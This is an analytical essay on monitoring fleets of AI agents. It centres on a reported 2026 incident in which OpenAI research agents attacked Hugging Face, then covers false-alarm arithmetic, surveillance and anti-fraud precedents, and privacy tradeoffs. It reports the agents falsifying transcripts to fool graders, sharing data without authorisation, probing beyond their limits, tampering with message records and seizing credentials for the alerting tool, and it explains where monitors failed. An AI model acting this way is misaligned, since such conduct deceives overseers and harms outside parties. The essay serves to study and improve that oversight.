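There are good reasons to discount OpenAI's claims somewhat. The company made them after it knew what to look for. It had improved its monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour while reviewing past runs, but it does not say how much of that improvement went into the monitor it now uses. It also does not say how many runs it used to test auto-review, or how often either system would have flagged agents that were following the rules. Wijk and colleagues could not check the claims because safeguards were outside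 the agreed scope of their investigation.

False alarms matter particularly in a hacking test. OpenAI also writes that the safety classifiers in its public products would have flagged the agents' output in ExploitGym as unsafe. But those classifiers are designed to detect dangerous hacking, which the test requires, so they would presumably flag honest attempts too. A useful monitor would have to distinguish an agent attacking its assigned target from one attacking Hugging Face.

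Before the two detailed accounts appeared, Küsters also objected in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting misbehaviour in one transcript is different from raising useful alarms across millions. The events of 27 June support this. The port-sweep alert that day gave staff two weeks to act, and they let the run continue. A page from the reasoning monitor on 9 or 10 July would have given them a day or two. This comparison is a little unfair to the reasoning monitor, since a version that also covered training in May might have raised an alarm much earlier.

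#### A trend across training runs

OpenAI's review of past training suggests a way to combine the two approaches. The company used its reasoning monitor to label individual transcripts, then plotted how often each kind of behaviour occurred during a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents increasingly probed their surroundings beyond the permitted limits. Unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant overall, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

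A monitor that tracked only the total would have missed the change in communication, but someone watching the serious cases might have seen it before July. This finding was also made with hindsight, and OpenAI chose the categories after learning what went wrong.

#### How well AI reviewers read the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were long, often many millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits over the six days. These analysis agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators could not rule out that the analysis agents were misleading them, since other copies of the same model had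 taken part in the attack.

Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaints about this analysis and concludes that monitoring agents' reasoning may not be a particularly effective defence. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because reconstructing how 1,200 agents worked together is much harder than noticing that one of them is attacking another company. The difficulties with the analysis are better evidence of how AI reviewers would perform in a long investigation after an alarm.

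### Transcripts the agents had altered

Any monitor also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined. The falsified parts showed a different command from the one the agent's machine ran, or output that the command had not produced. The investigators' first search for deception found none of these cases. A later search designed to find them still missed some known ones, including one by the agent that had founded the main message board.

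All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the automatic grader and rarely mentioned hiding anything from people. Preparing the deception also left traces in the transcript, and a separate search found no agent trying to disguise its written reasoning. The investigators cannot rule out more skilful tampering that they missed, but they would have expected to see some intermediate attempts if it had occurred.

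OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that reach its graders or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified output in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The company's monitors may read a different log, or its statement may refer only to the attempts that its own review found. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so their report does not address the difference.

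Whichever explanation is right, a second log from the network or an outside service could have exposed the substitution only if the hidden command affected something outside the agent's machine.

Activity records were also at risk in this incident. Agents tried to edit or delete messages on the board, though the investigators saw none succeed by 13 July. But agents had administrator control of the repository by then, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July. On 19 July, in the hours between the alert and the shutdown, agents also obtained credentials for the security tool that had issued the alert.

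### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has expanded both kinds of monitoring. For activity monitoring, it is setting up a common standard for recording account use, network traffic and administrative changes across its research systems. New sensors on individual machines check for unusual workloads and attempts to gain extra privileges. Network monitors check for unusual volumes of data and signs that data is leaving. OpenAI is also adding decoys that should attract only an intruder, and automated tests of whether its alarms still work.

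The reasoning monitor now covers reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which models practise tasks for reward) and evaluations of OpenAI's most advanced models. The company aims to extend it to every run in which a model can use tools. The new 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity reverses the decision of 27 June, when the run continued by default. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

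Other changes deal with what happens after an alarm. OpenAI is writing rules for which behaviours staff must report upwards, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. It is also deciding in advance who is authorised to pause work, and building tools to stop every run of a given evaluation at once. These measures address the June failure more directly than another detector would, because the information was already available.

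Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview quoted on the blog thezvi that the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. According to the same interview, OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and was delaying a larger training run until new safeguards were in place.

OpenAI first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which has updates from July to September. OpenAI still ranks the incident as the most severe of its kind that it has identified.

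OpenAI's technical report doesn't describe any monitor that reads transcripts from different runs together. If another group of agents began to cooperate, the first warning would therefore probably still come from a single agent's run or from a security alert.

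## False alarms and human review

OpenAI's security tools raised a correct alarm in June 2026, but the staff on call let the run continue. *After the Breach* (2024), a review of how companies respond to security incidents, traces the 2013 data theft from the retailer Target to a similar mistake, in which analysts missed a real alert. Reviewers are more likely to make such mistakes when most alerts they see are false. If misbehaviour is rare, even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alerts.

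### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a fleet produces a million transcripts a day, 10 of which are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall flags 9 of the 10. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless transcripts, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

The share of alarms that are real is called precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + \alpha\,(1-\pi)}$$

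Here $r$ is the recall, $\alpha$ is the false positive rate and $\pi$ is the share of transcripts that are harmful. In this example, raising recall to 100% would add only one true alarm a day, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold would remove about 900 false ones.

The table shows how much human review each false positive rate would require. It assumes 15 minutes per alert, which *After the Breach* gives as an example of an analyst's time limit.

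| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47% | 14,700 | 0.06% | 3,700 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% | 27 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% | 5 hours |

At the lowest rate that Brown and colleagues reported for their monitor with stored evidence (the top row), the operator would need about 460 people working eight-hour days. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate alerts over tens of millions of trajectories, a rate of at most 0.01%. Monitors that compare transcripts have not yet been shown to work at such low rates.

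Network security has the same gap between research and practice. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that published detection methods would generate 442,000 false alarms on realistic traffic, while one organisation received about 14 alerts an hour.

Operators can reduce the load on reviewers by having a stronger model check each alarm first. If that model keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 8 true and 10 false alarms a day reach reviewers, and overall recall falls from 90% to 81%. The stronger model may do worse than this in practice, because the false alarms it receives come from the harmless transcripts that look most like misbehaviour.

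Operators can also concentrate on the riskiest agents, as *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) recommends. Suppose these agents produce a tenth of the fleet's transcripts, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones. Monitoring only that tenth would produce about 7 true alarms and 100 false ones a day, but it would miss the other two harmful transcripts.

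### Counting accounts instead of transcripts

Suppose the million transcripts come from 20,000 accounts with 50 each, and the ten harmful ones come from five of those accounts. One account in 4,000 is then harmful, compared with one transcript in 100,000. A monitor that judges each account once a day, with the same recall and false positive rate as before, would raise about 20 false alarms and 4.5 true ones, so about 18% of its alarms would be real.

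A 0.1% false positive rate is hard to achieve for whole accounts. If the monitor flags any account with at least one flagged transcript, and its errors are independent, the false positive rate for an account with 50 transcripts is $1 - 0.999^{50} = 4.9\%$. That would produce about 975 false alarms a day, only slightly fewer than before. Grouping alerts by account helps much more when one account causes many of them, as might happen when a company tests its own security.

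Longer histories do not have to cause more false alarms. *TRACK* (2026), a study of money-laundering detection, tested ways of scoring a whole account from its transactions. Methods that focused on the most suspicious transactions kept a low false positive rate when the history included more ordinary activity. Averaging all transactions could dilute the evidence, and the scores shifted when a fuller history replaced a short one.

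An alert about an account also takes longer to review than one about a single transcript. Twenty false alarms about accounts with 50 transcripts each cover 1,000 transcripts, as many as the original monitor flagged by mistake. The operator saves time only if reviewers can decide after reading a few of each account's transcripts, so the alert should show which transcripts raised the score and what connects them.

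The number of false alarms can be an even more misleading measure of harm when each alarm covers a group. If the operator sorts the 20,000 accounts into 400 groups of 50, a false positive rate of 0.1% per group per day means one false alarm every two and a half days. Each one exposes 50 innocent accounts to review, or cuts them all off if the operator suspends the whole group, so the average is still 20 innocent accounts a day. Since the members of a group often work for the same company, one mistake could also stop all of that company's agents. Operators should therefore count the accounts affected as well as the alarms, and suspend only the members they have individual evidence against.

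### Telephone records and terrorism

The United States has tried an approach like geo-chaining that used telephone numbers in place of locations. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of nearly all calls handled by certain American telephone companies. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. Analysts started from a number with a suspected link to terrorism, then followed its contacts for up to three steps.

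The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme in 2014 with access to classified evidence. Intelligence agencies had named 12 cases in which the records contributed to a success. The board found none in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who had sent money to a terrorist group abroad and was not planning an attack.

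In most of the other cases, the FBI already had the same information. In 2009, for example, investigators learned from intercepted emails of a plot to bomb the New York subway. The telephone records later supplied a number for one of the plotters, whom the FBI already knew about. The board acknowledged that intelligence work is cumulative and that a tool can be useful without providing the decisive clue. In five cases, the records helped show that a suspect or plot had no American connection, which saved investigators from following false leads.

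A narrower programme, limited to two steps, replaced this one in 2015. Even so, 14 court orders in 2018 brought in 434 million records on more than 19 million telephone numbers, according to PCLOB's second review in 2020. That is more than 1.3 million numbers per order, although the records include duplicates and numbers that businesses use for marketing. Of 15 intelligence reports that used the records, two gave the FBI unique information, according to *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020). The FBI vetted a person because of one report and took no further action, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 over compliance problems.

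The poor results of these programmes show that following links from suspects quickly takes in a vast number of innocent people, and may add little to what investigators can learn in other ways. A fleet operator would have the same difficulty if it followed links through a tool that every agent uses. The results are not mainly an example of the base-rate problem, because the programmes started from suspects.

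#### The argument against searching for patterns

*Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) strongly criticized searching everyone's records for suspicious patterns. Jonas was chief scientist of an IBM group that worked on entity resolution, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They supported following links from known suspects instead. Two of the September 2001 hijackers were suspects before the attacks, and investigators could have found others through the addresses, telephone numbers and credit card that the hijackers shared.

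Jonas and Harper objected to pattern searches partly because terrorist attacks are too few and too different to provide a reliable pattern. Marketers, by contrast, can learn from millions of customers, and card companies from thousands of frauds a year. Investigators could look for anything unusual instead, but terrorists could defeat that by acting as normally as possible. Jonas and Harper also used the base-rate argument that a 99% accurate system would wrongly identify about 3 million people as suspects in a population of 300 million.

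After the 2001 attacks, Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, searched for people with possible links to terrorism. His list of the 1,200 biggest threats included five of the 19 hijackers. Jonas and Harper considered this a failure because more than 99% of the people on the list had nothing to do with the attacks, and because Asher already knew who had carried them out.

The second criticism is decisive, but the strength of the first depends on how expensive and intrusive it is to check each name. Finding five of the 19 hijackers among 1,200 people would have been remarkable if Asher had done it beforehand. Investigating 1,200 people is both expensive and intrusive, whereas a company can have a model reread 1,200 of its own agents' transcripts fairly cheaply. The base-rate argument is therefore weaker for a company's own fleet. It is stronger for a provider whose transcripts contain its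 customers' private business, because rereading those is intrusive too.

In testimony to the US Senate, Taipale (2007) disagreed with critics of data mining. He argued that counterterrorism needed predictive tools and that measures such as tamper-proof audit logs could help protect privacy.

### Insider threats and money laundering

Google has had more success with a related method for detecting employees who misuse their access. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system the company has used since 2018. One neural network represents an employee's job and colleagues as a list of numbers, and another does the same for a document or internal website, based on who has opened it before. The system rates an access as more suspicious the further apart the two lists are. Google trained the networks without examples of attacks, by teaching them to tell real accesses from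 random pairings of employees and resources.

To test the system, 15 employees acted as attackers and spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Their activity was mixed with that of more than 100,000 others. If analysts had ranked single events, they would have had to check thousands a day to detect activity against three of the four targets. When the system ranked people by their past week of activity, ten checks a day were enough to find three or four of the 15 attackers. That is roughly one attacker per 40 checks over the two weeks, assuming that analysts recognise every attacker they check.

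The way the system adds up a person's activity was important. It groups similar actions into clusters, takes the highest score from each and adds those together:

$$g = \sum_{X} \max_{a \in X} f(a)$$

where $f(a)$ is the score of action $a$ and $X$ is a cluster. If someone opens 100 nearly identical pages that score 0.6 and two unrelated documents that score 0.9 and 0.8, the total is 2.3. A plain sum would give 61.7, mostly from the repeated pages. Using the plain sum, the average or the single highest score required orders of magnitude more checks to find the same number of attackers.

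This is good evidence that judging entities instead of events can make the workload manageable, but at that workload the system missed 11 or 12 of the 15 attackers. Kantchelian and colleagues add that it cannot detect someone who misuses files related to their own job. The system also does not cover AI agents, because it relies on meetings, code reviews and management structure to determine who works with whom.

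One of its filters could be harmful in an agent fleet. The filter ignores an unusual action if several people with similar colleagues did much the same thing, on the assumption that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. For internal web requests, the filter reduced the lowest false positive rates by a factor of more than 20. But copies of one model can misbehave together. When hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, such a filter might have treated them as colleagues on a shared project and ignored their actions.

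Banks have monitored transactions for signs of money laundering for much longer, and most of their alarms are still false. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) cites figures of 95–98% for the share of alarms that are false, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) notes that it can exceed 98%. The industry often calls this share the false positive rate, a term that in statistics means the share of harmless transactions that raise an alarm. The remaining alarms are cases that a bank officer judged suspicious, and they may not involve money laundering. Banks usually hear little from the authorities about the reports they file, so they have few chances to learn which suspicions were correct.

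Banks tolerate this partly because they can face heavy fines for missing a laundering scheme. Better models have reduced the work somewhat. According to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. The value of that trade-off depends on how serious the missed cases are.

*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a test at another bank, where a model scored the alerts from some of the bank's simpler rules. The bank automatically closed the alerts with the lowest scores, and a separate team then checked them. Fleet operators could have a separate team check a random sample of closed alerts. If a model closes 900 alerts and reviewers find one real case in a sample of 90, the model has probably closed about ten real cases, though an estimate based on a single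 case is very uncertain.

### Which lessons carry over to AI agents?

Fleet operators have some advantages over banks and intelligence agencies. A bank sees only the payments that pass through its own accounts, while a fleet operator can log nearly everything its agents do. It can also rerun an agent on the same task. If the agent takes the same suspicious step in eight of ten reruns, reviewers know it was not a one-off. The operator can also plant synthetic attacks to estimate recall without waiting for real ones.

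Each advantage has limits. Complete logs are expensive, and Srikumar and Nguyen point out that network security teams often save money by recording only a sample of traffic, such as one packet in 1,000. Sampling works for measuring traffic volume but would ruin most attempts to link agents. If an operator kept one event in 1,000, a campaign of 40 events would leave no record 96% of the time, and both halves of a given exchange between two agents would be kept one time in a million. Reruns cannot recreate changes in the outside world, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

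A change to a shared model can make thousands of agents set off the same alarm in one afternoon, so false alarms arrive in bursts that reviewers cannot keep up with. Operators also have very few confirmed campaigns to learn from, much the same problem that Jonas and Harper describe for terrorism investigators. Operators can create as many synthetic campaigns as they like, but a monitor trained on these may learn to detect only the kinds of misbehaviour its designers imagined.

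### Who reads the alerts

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fleet in the example would produce an alarm about every 86 seconds. If each took 15 minutes to review, ten or eleven reviewers would be busy at any time, on average. The operator would need more than that to meet a 30-minute deadline like OpenAI's, because alarms do not arrive evenly.

The operator can pause each flagged agent until someone has looked at it. If the average pause is 30 minutes, 1,000 false alarms a day take up 500 hours of agent time. That may be acceptable because the agents can usually resume, but a pause can do damage if an agent is halfway through moving a customer's database.

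Reviewers also need to understand the work the agents do. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses agents to check new customers, where a reviewer might have to decide whether an agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against someone. Experience in sorting security alerts would not be enough for that. They also cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff at security operations centres, who receive thousands of alerts a day.

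OpenAI gives users part of the job of reviewing alarms for its long-running model. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Users know what they asked for, so they can often decide quickly. But they also want the work finished, and they usually see only their own sessions. If forty users' agents each copied part of a customer list, none of the users could tell that their agent was part of a campaign. Alarms about groups of agents therefore have to go to someone with permission to read several users' transcripts and the authority to stop all the agents involved.

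### Measuring the whole process

A monitor can flag an attack without anyone acting on it, so its recall does not show how well the whole process works. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines this problem at companies that review their agents' transcripts after the agents have acted. The paper found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published information about such monitoring, and that outsiders could not use this information to judge how effective the monitoring was.

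Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harmful actions a misaligned model might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but later filters can discard some of the flagged transcripts before a person sees them. GovAI wants companies to publish four measures. The values in the table are hypothetical.

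| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Share of model outputs that the company monitors, for each type of deployment | 95% |
| Share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers | 72% (the monitor flags 90%, and later filters keep 80% of those) |
| Share of the attacks reaching reviewers that they escalate | 70% |
| Delay between an attack and its detection | 4 hours |

If attacks are equally likely in monitored and unmonitored work, this company would escalate $0.95 \times 0.72 \times 0.70 = 48\%$ of them, though it could truthfully advertise a monitor that flags 90%. Attacks may be concentrated in unmonitored work, which would make coverage matter even more than in this example. OpenAI was not monitoring agents' reasoning in the research runs that led to the Hugging Face attack.

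The delay also affects how much harm an agent can do. Srikumar and Nguyen describe an internal Meta agent that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

GovAI's fifth recommendation is that synthetic attacks should resemble those a misaligned model might attempt, because otherwise the second and third measures mean little. This resemblance is hard to verify because there are so few real attacks to compare them with.

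### Testing an activity-based monitor

GovAI's measures suit monitors that judge one transcript at a time. For an activity-based monitor, the synthetic attacks should be whole campaigns, including some in which every transcript gets past a good per-transcript monitor. They should vary in size, in length, and in how clearly the event records connect the agents. Testing a slow campaign in real time takes a long time, but an operator can insert synthetic events into several months of old logs and replay them in a day. The agents in those logs cannot react to the monitor, so a replay would not show how agents adapt to it.

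The harmless traffic in a test should include agents that cooperate as instructed, copies that act alike, companies testing their own security, and at least one model update. If it included only unrelated everyday tasks, coordination would look much more suspicious than it is in a working fleet, where harmless agents also coordinate.

Testers should also compare the activity-based monitor with a per-transcript monitor that uses the same amount of computing power and reviewers' time. For example, each monitor could send enough alerts to fill 25 hours of reviewers' time a day, and testers could count the campaigns that reviewers found through only one of the monitors. Matching the number of alerts instead would be unfair, because an alert about a group takes longer to read. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats keeping information between requests as a separate design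 choice, so testers should also vary whether the monitors do this.

Showing that a false positive rate is very low takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001%, a monitor has to check about 300,000 independent harmless transcripts without a false alarm. Showing that the rate for groups is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless groups, again with no false alarms. A fleet with 400 groups would supply that many daily results in just over a week, but results from the same group on successive days are not independent, so the test should run for much longer. The test report should include how many innocent accounts each false alarm exposed to review.

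Finally, the people who normally handle alerts should take part without knowing which attacks are synthetic. Adding 100 attacks a day to the fleet in the example would raise the share of alarms worth escalating from 0.9% to about 9%. Each reviewer would then find something about every three hours, instead of every three or four working days, and might pay closer attention as a result. Adding one or two attacks a day for several months would give a more realistic estimate of how often tired reviewers dismiss a real alarm.

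## What fleet monitoring reveals about people

A false alarm about an account can lead a reviewer to read the work of someone who did nothing wrong. Activity-based monitoring also reduces privacy on days without alarms, because the operator has to keep records of everybody to know what is normal.

### An agent's record also describes its user

Suppose a woman has an agent that runs errands for her. Its event records for one morning show that it booked an appointment with a family lawyer at 7:40, checked the balance of a joint bank account at 7:52, searched for one-bedroom flats at 8:15 and messaged her sister at 8:20. The records contain nothing she wrote, but anyone who read them would guess that she was thinking of leaving her partner.

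A baseline of an agent's normal activity reveals even more about its user, because the operator has to work out which shops, clinics, employers and friends the agent deals with, and when. A sudden change could mean that someone has hijacked the agent or that the user has lost her job or fallen ill, and the monitor records it in either case.

Some agents now work across much of a person's life. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across whatever apps the user connects. The log of one such agent could combine information that a bank, a phone company and an employer would otherwise hold separately.

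The two kinds of monitoring differ in what they need to know about users.

| | Per-transcript monitor | Activity-based monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The whole transcript | Sometimes only times, tools and targets, but content too if it groups transcripts by topic |
| How long it needs the data | Until it has a score | Weeks or months |
| Links between accounts | None | Shared payment cards, addresses, files and timing |
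| Comparison between users | None | Needed for most baselines |

Activity-based monitoring gives the operator a long history of a user's habits and contacts, even if the monitor never processes a sentence the user typed. A per-transcript monitor processes more of what people write, but the operator can delete each transcript once the monitor has scored it.

### How little it takes to identify someone

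Removing names from an agent's activity history protects users less than it seems to. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, and an outsider knows something about one of them that is true of only one user in 1,000, such as the hour in which her agent booked a certain hotel. That leaves about 100 candidates. If the outsider learns a second fact that is equally rare and independent of the first, on average only 0.1 other users will match both.

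Location records show the same effect. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the mobile phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points, each an approximate place and an hour, were enough to distinguish 95% of them. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* describes this as identifying users with 95% accuracy, which slightly overstates the result, because 95% is the share of people whose trace is unique. To identify someone, an outsider still has to learn where that person was at four different times, though this is often easy. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* lists several supposedly anonymous datasets in which researchers identified people or vehicles, including New York taxi journeys and Netflix ratings, which they matched with public film reviews.

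*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* found that people are not much safer from being identified in a larger dataset. Its lowest estimate of the risk was 22%, while a United Nations centre for humanitarian data accepts at most 5%.

Telephone records can also reveal what a person would rather keep private. In 2016, Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell collected records from more than 800 volunteers, without the content of any call or message. One volunteer had been in contact with a cardiology group, a medical laboratory, a pharmacy and a hotline for a heart-monitoring device. The researchers inferred that this person had an irregular heartbeat and confirmed it from public sources.

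#### Evidence from agents' traffic

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an outsider, such as an internet provider or office firewall, could learn from agents that research questions on the web. The outsider would see which websites an agent contacted and when, but not the pages or the user's question. For a single question, an agent visited between 70 and 140 websites in a short time, far more than a person normally would.

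The researchers generated their own questions, recorded the resulting traffic, and trained a language model on these examples to infer the question from the traffic. By their own measure of similarity, the model recovered over 73% of the function and subject matter of users' prompts. Given several sessions by one user, it correctly inferred up to 19 of 32 traits, including gender, religion and political views. The method still worked when the outsider could not see 40% of the traffic. The traits came from invented personas, which may behave more consistently than real people, so the method could be less accurate for real users.

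Jeong and colleagues also tried to hide the users' interests, for example by having the agent make decoy searches or draw on fewer specialised websites. These defences made the inferences 29% less effective on average and barely affected the agent's work. Hiding from a fleet operator would be harder than hiding from an internet provider, because the operator also records the account, the tool and often the exact file or page.

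*Machine Learning Against Terrorism* argues on similar grounds that collecting only metadata (data about a communication, such as its time and recipient) does not reliably make surveillance less invasive. This seems right for agents. An operator that keeps event records but throws away transcripts may still know as much about users' lives, even though it knows less about what they said.

### Summaries, minimum group sizes and audits

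Anthropic's Clio, which groups conversations by topic, has four layers of privacy protection. It instructs both the model that summarises conversations and the model that describes clusters to leave out private details. It also discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any cluster whose description still contains private details. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include details that would identify a 15-person business.

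A check of the results for 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the cluster descriptions. This is encouraging, but the sample is the number of clusters, which is much smaller than 5,000. If each cluster had to contain at least 50 conversations, there were at most 100 clusters, and finding no leaks in 100 clusters is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 3%.

A deliberate attack exposed people much more effectively than ordinary use did. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical chats mixed with real conversations. They assumed an attacker who could add conversations to the data and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker recovered the target's medical history from up to 65% of the chats, with almost no wrong answers. The share fell when the system analysed more conversations at once,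 but the answers remained reliable. The model that audits the descriptions missed major leaks.

In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot that let outside researchers run studies with the system, and reported that hired testers could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the test did not cover attacks in which an outside researcher, or someone who knew one, added conversations to the data. The disagreement is mostly about how practical such an attack is on a service of Claude's size. It matters most for results that a company publishes or shares, because an attacker must see the descriptions to learn anything.

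The minimum group size is a more basic problem for monitoring. If the minimum is 50 accounts, a campaign that runs 40 accounts and forms its own cluster won't appear in the results. If the 40 accounts instead fall into a cluster of 2,000 accounts, they make up 2% of it, and a model that reads 50 conversations before describing the cluster will see about one from the campaign.

Lowering the minimum to 10 would reveal the campaign, but it would also reveal the 15-person business. No minimum can separate a ring of 15 accounts from a firm of 15 people. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off both the minimum sizes and the final audit. It instead limits who can see the results and takes no automatic action against accounts based on a cluster alone. The published privacy tests are therefore weak evidence about the privacy of safety monitoring.

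### Differential privacy

Summaries and minimum sizes come with no mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy does. It requires an algorithm to give almost the same results whether or not the data include a particular record:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

Here $M$ is the algorithm, $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ by one record, and $E$ is any set of possible results. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure.

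Suppose an operator wants to tell its analysts how many accounts contacted an obscure server today. It can satisfy the definition by adding random noise to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, so a true count of 40 might appear as 39 or 42. Including a given account in the data makes any published number at most 2.7 times as likely, so an analyst learns very little about any one account.

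The guarantee protects guilty accounts as well. If $\delta$ is zero and the monitor has a false positive rate of $\alpha$, its chance of detecting a ring of $k$ accounts is limited to

$$\text{recall} \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\alpha$$

The table applies this to the server, assuming that no innocent account contacts it and that the noise alone causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time.

| Accounts in the ring | Chance of an alarm, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Chance of an alarm, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
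|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 15% | 0.2% |
| 40 | Over 99.9% | 5% |

With $\varepsilon = 1$, an operator can detect a ring of forty accounts while still protecting each one. But the alarm contains only a count. To identify the accounts, someone has to go back to the unprotected records, which the operator must have kept.

#### What it costs in practice

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private system similar to Clio, built by Google researchers. The system adds noise when it chooses cluster centres and again when it counts each cluster's members. For each conversation in a cluster, a model picks a few keywords from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model summarises the cluster from the most frequent keywords without seeing any conversation.

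Liu and colleagues compared the summaries with those of a simplified Clio that had no formal privacy guarantee. The private system covered 72% of the topics at its weakest privacy setting and 8% at its strictest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The researchers suspect the method may systematically lose certain kinds of conversation. These are probably the rare kinds, in which case campaigns would be among the first to disappear.

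At the weakest setting, the $\varepsilon$ values for all the stages add up to 17, which allows some results to be 24 million times as likely when a conversation is included as when it is left out. At the strictest setting they add up to 5, a factor of about 150. Actual leaks may be far smaller than these limits, but the settings that preserved most of the topics gave almost no formal guarantee.

The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person, so for someone with ten conversations in the data, $\varepsilon$ is ten times as large. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work. A fleet operator would need it because one user's agent may produce dozens of transcripts a day.

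The noise did not make the summaries noticeably worse. In pairwise comparisons, a language model chose the private summaries 62–70% of the time, though it rated both kinds very low. Differential privacy is therefore reasonable for publishing statistics about a fleet, but poorly suited to finding small groups in it.

### Short retention

Deleting records early protects users against leaks, curious employees and later changes of policy. It hampers investigations most when misbehaviour is slow. In the earlier example of an agent that copied slightly more data than it should, the CUSUM raised an alarm after 29 days on average. If transcripts were kept for only 30 days, investigators would often find that the first suspicious ones had just been deleted. With the stricter limit on false alarms, detection took 58 days, and about half the evidence would be missing.

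The CUSUM needs only its running total, so an operator could delete the content after a few days and keep one number per agent. The CUSUM would still raise alarms, but the operator could no longer check them or use old records to explain new ones.

#### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

AI companies usually keep data from business customers who use their API, the interface for other software, for no more than 30 days. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, according to documentation quoted by IntuitionLabs. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limit for its API, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its usage policy. When a consumer deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its systems within 30 days, but it may keep de-identified data for up to five years if the user allows training on their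 chats.

Some businesses have zero data retention, meaning the AI company stores none of their prompts or responses after answering. OpenAI grants this only to customers it has approved. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for such customers, so it has a record of how suspicious each request looked but not of the request itself.

That arrangement allows per-transcript monitoring but prevents most other kinds. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for customers who previously had none. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt to try to get past a model's safety rules. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk but called it essential,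 according to a later risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also says that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, but proposes to find them without letting OpenAI's staff see the content. Under its Private Safety Processing, either the customer stores the data, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns and sends OpenAI the category and severity of any problem. The rollout began on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. It does not cover consumer plans.

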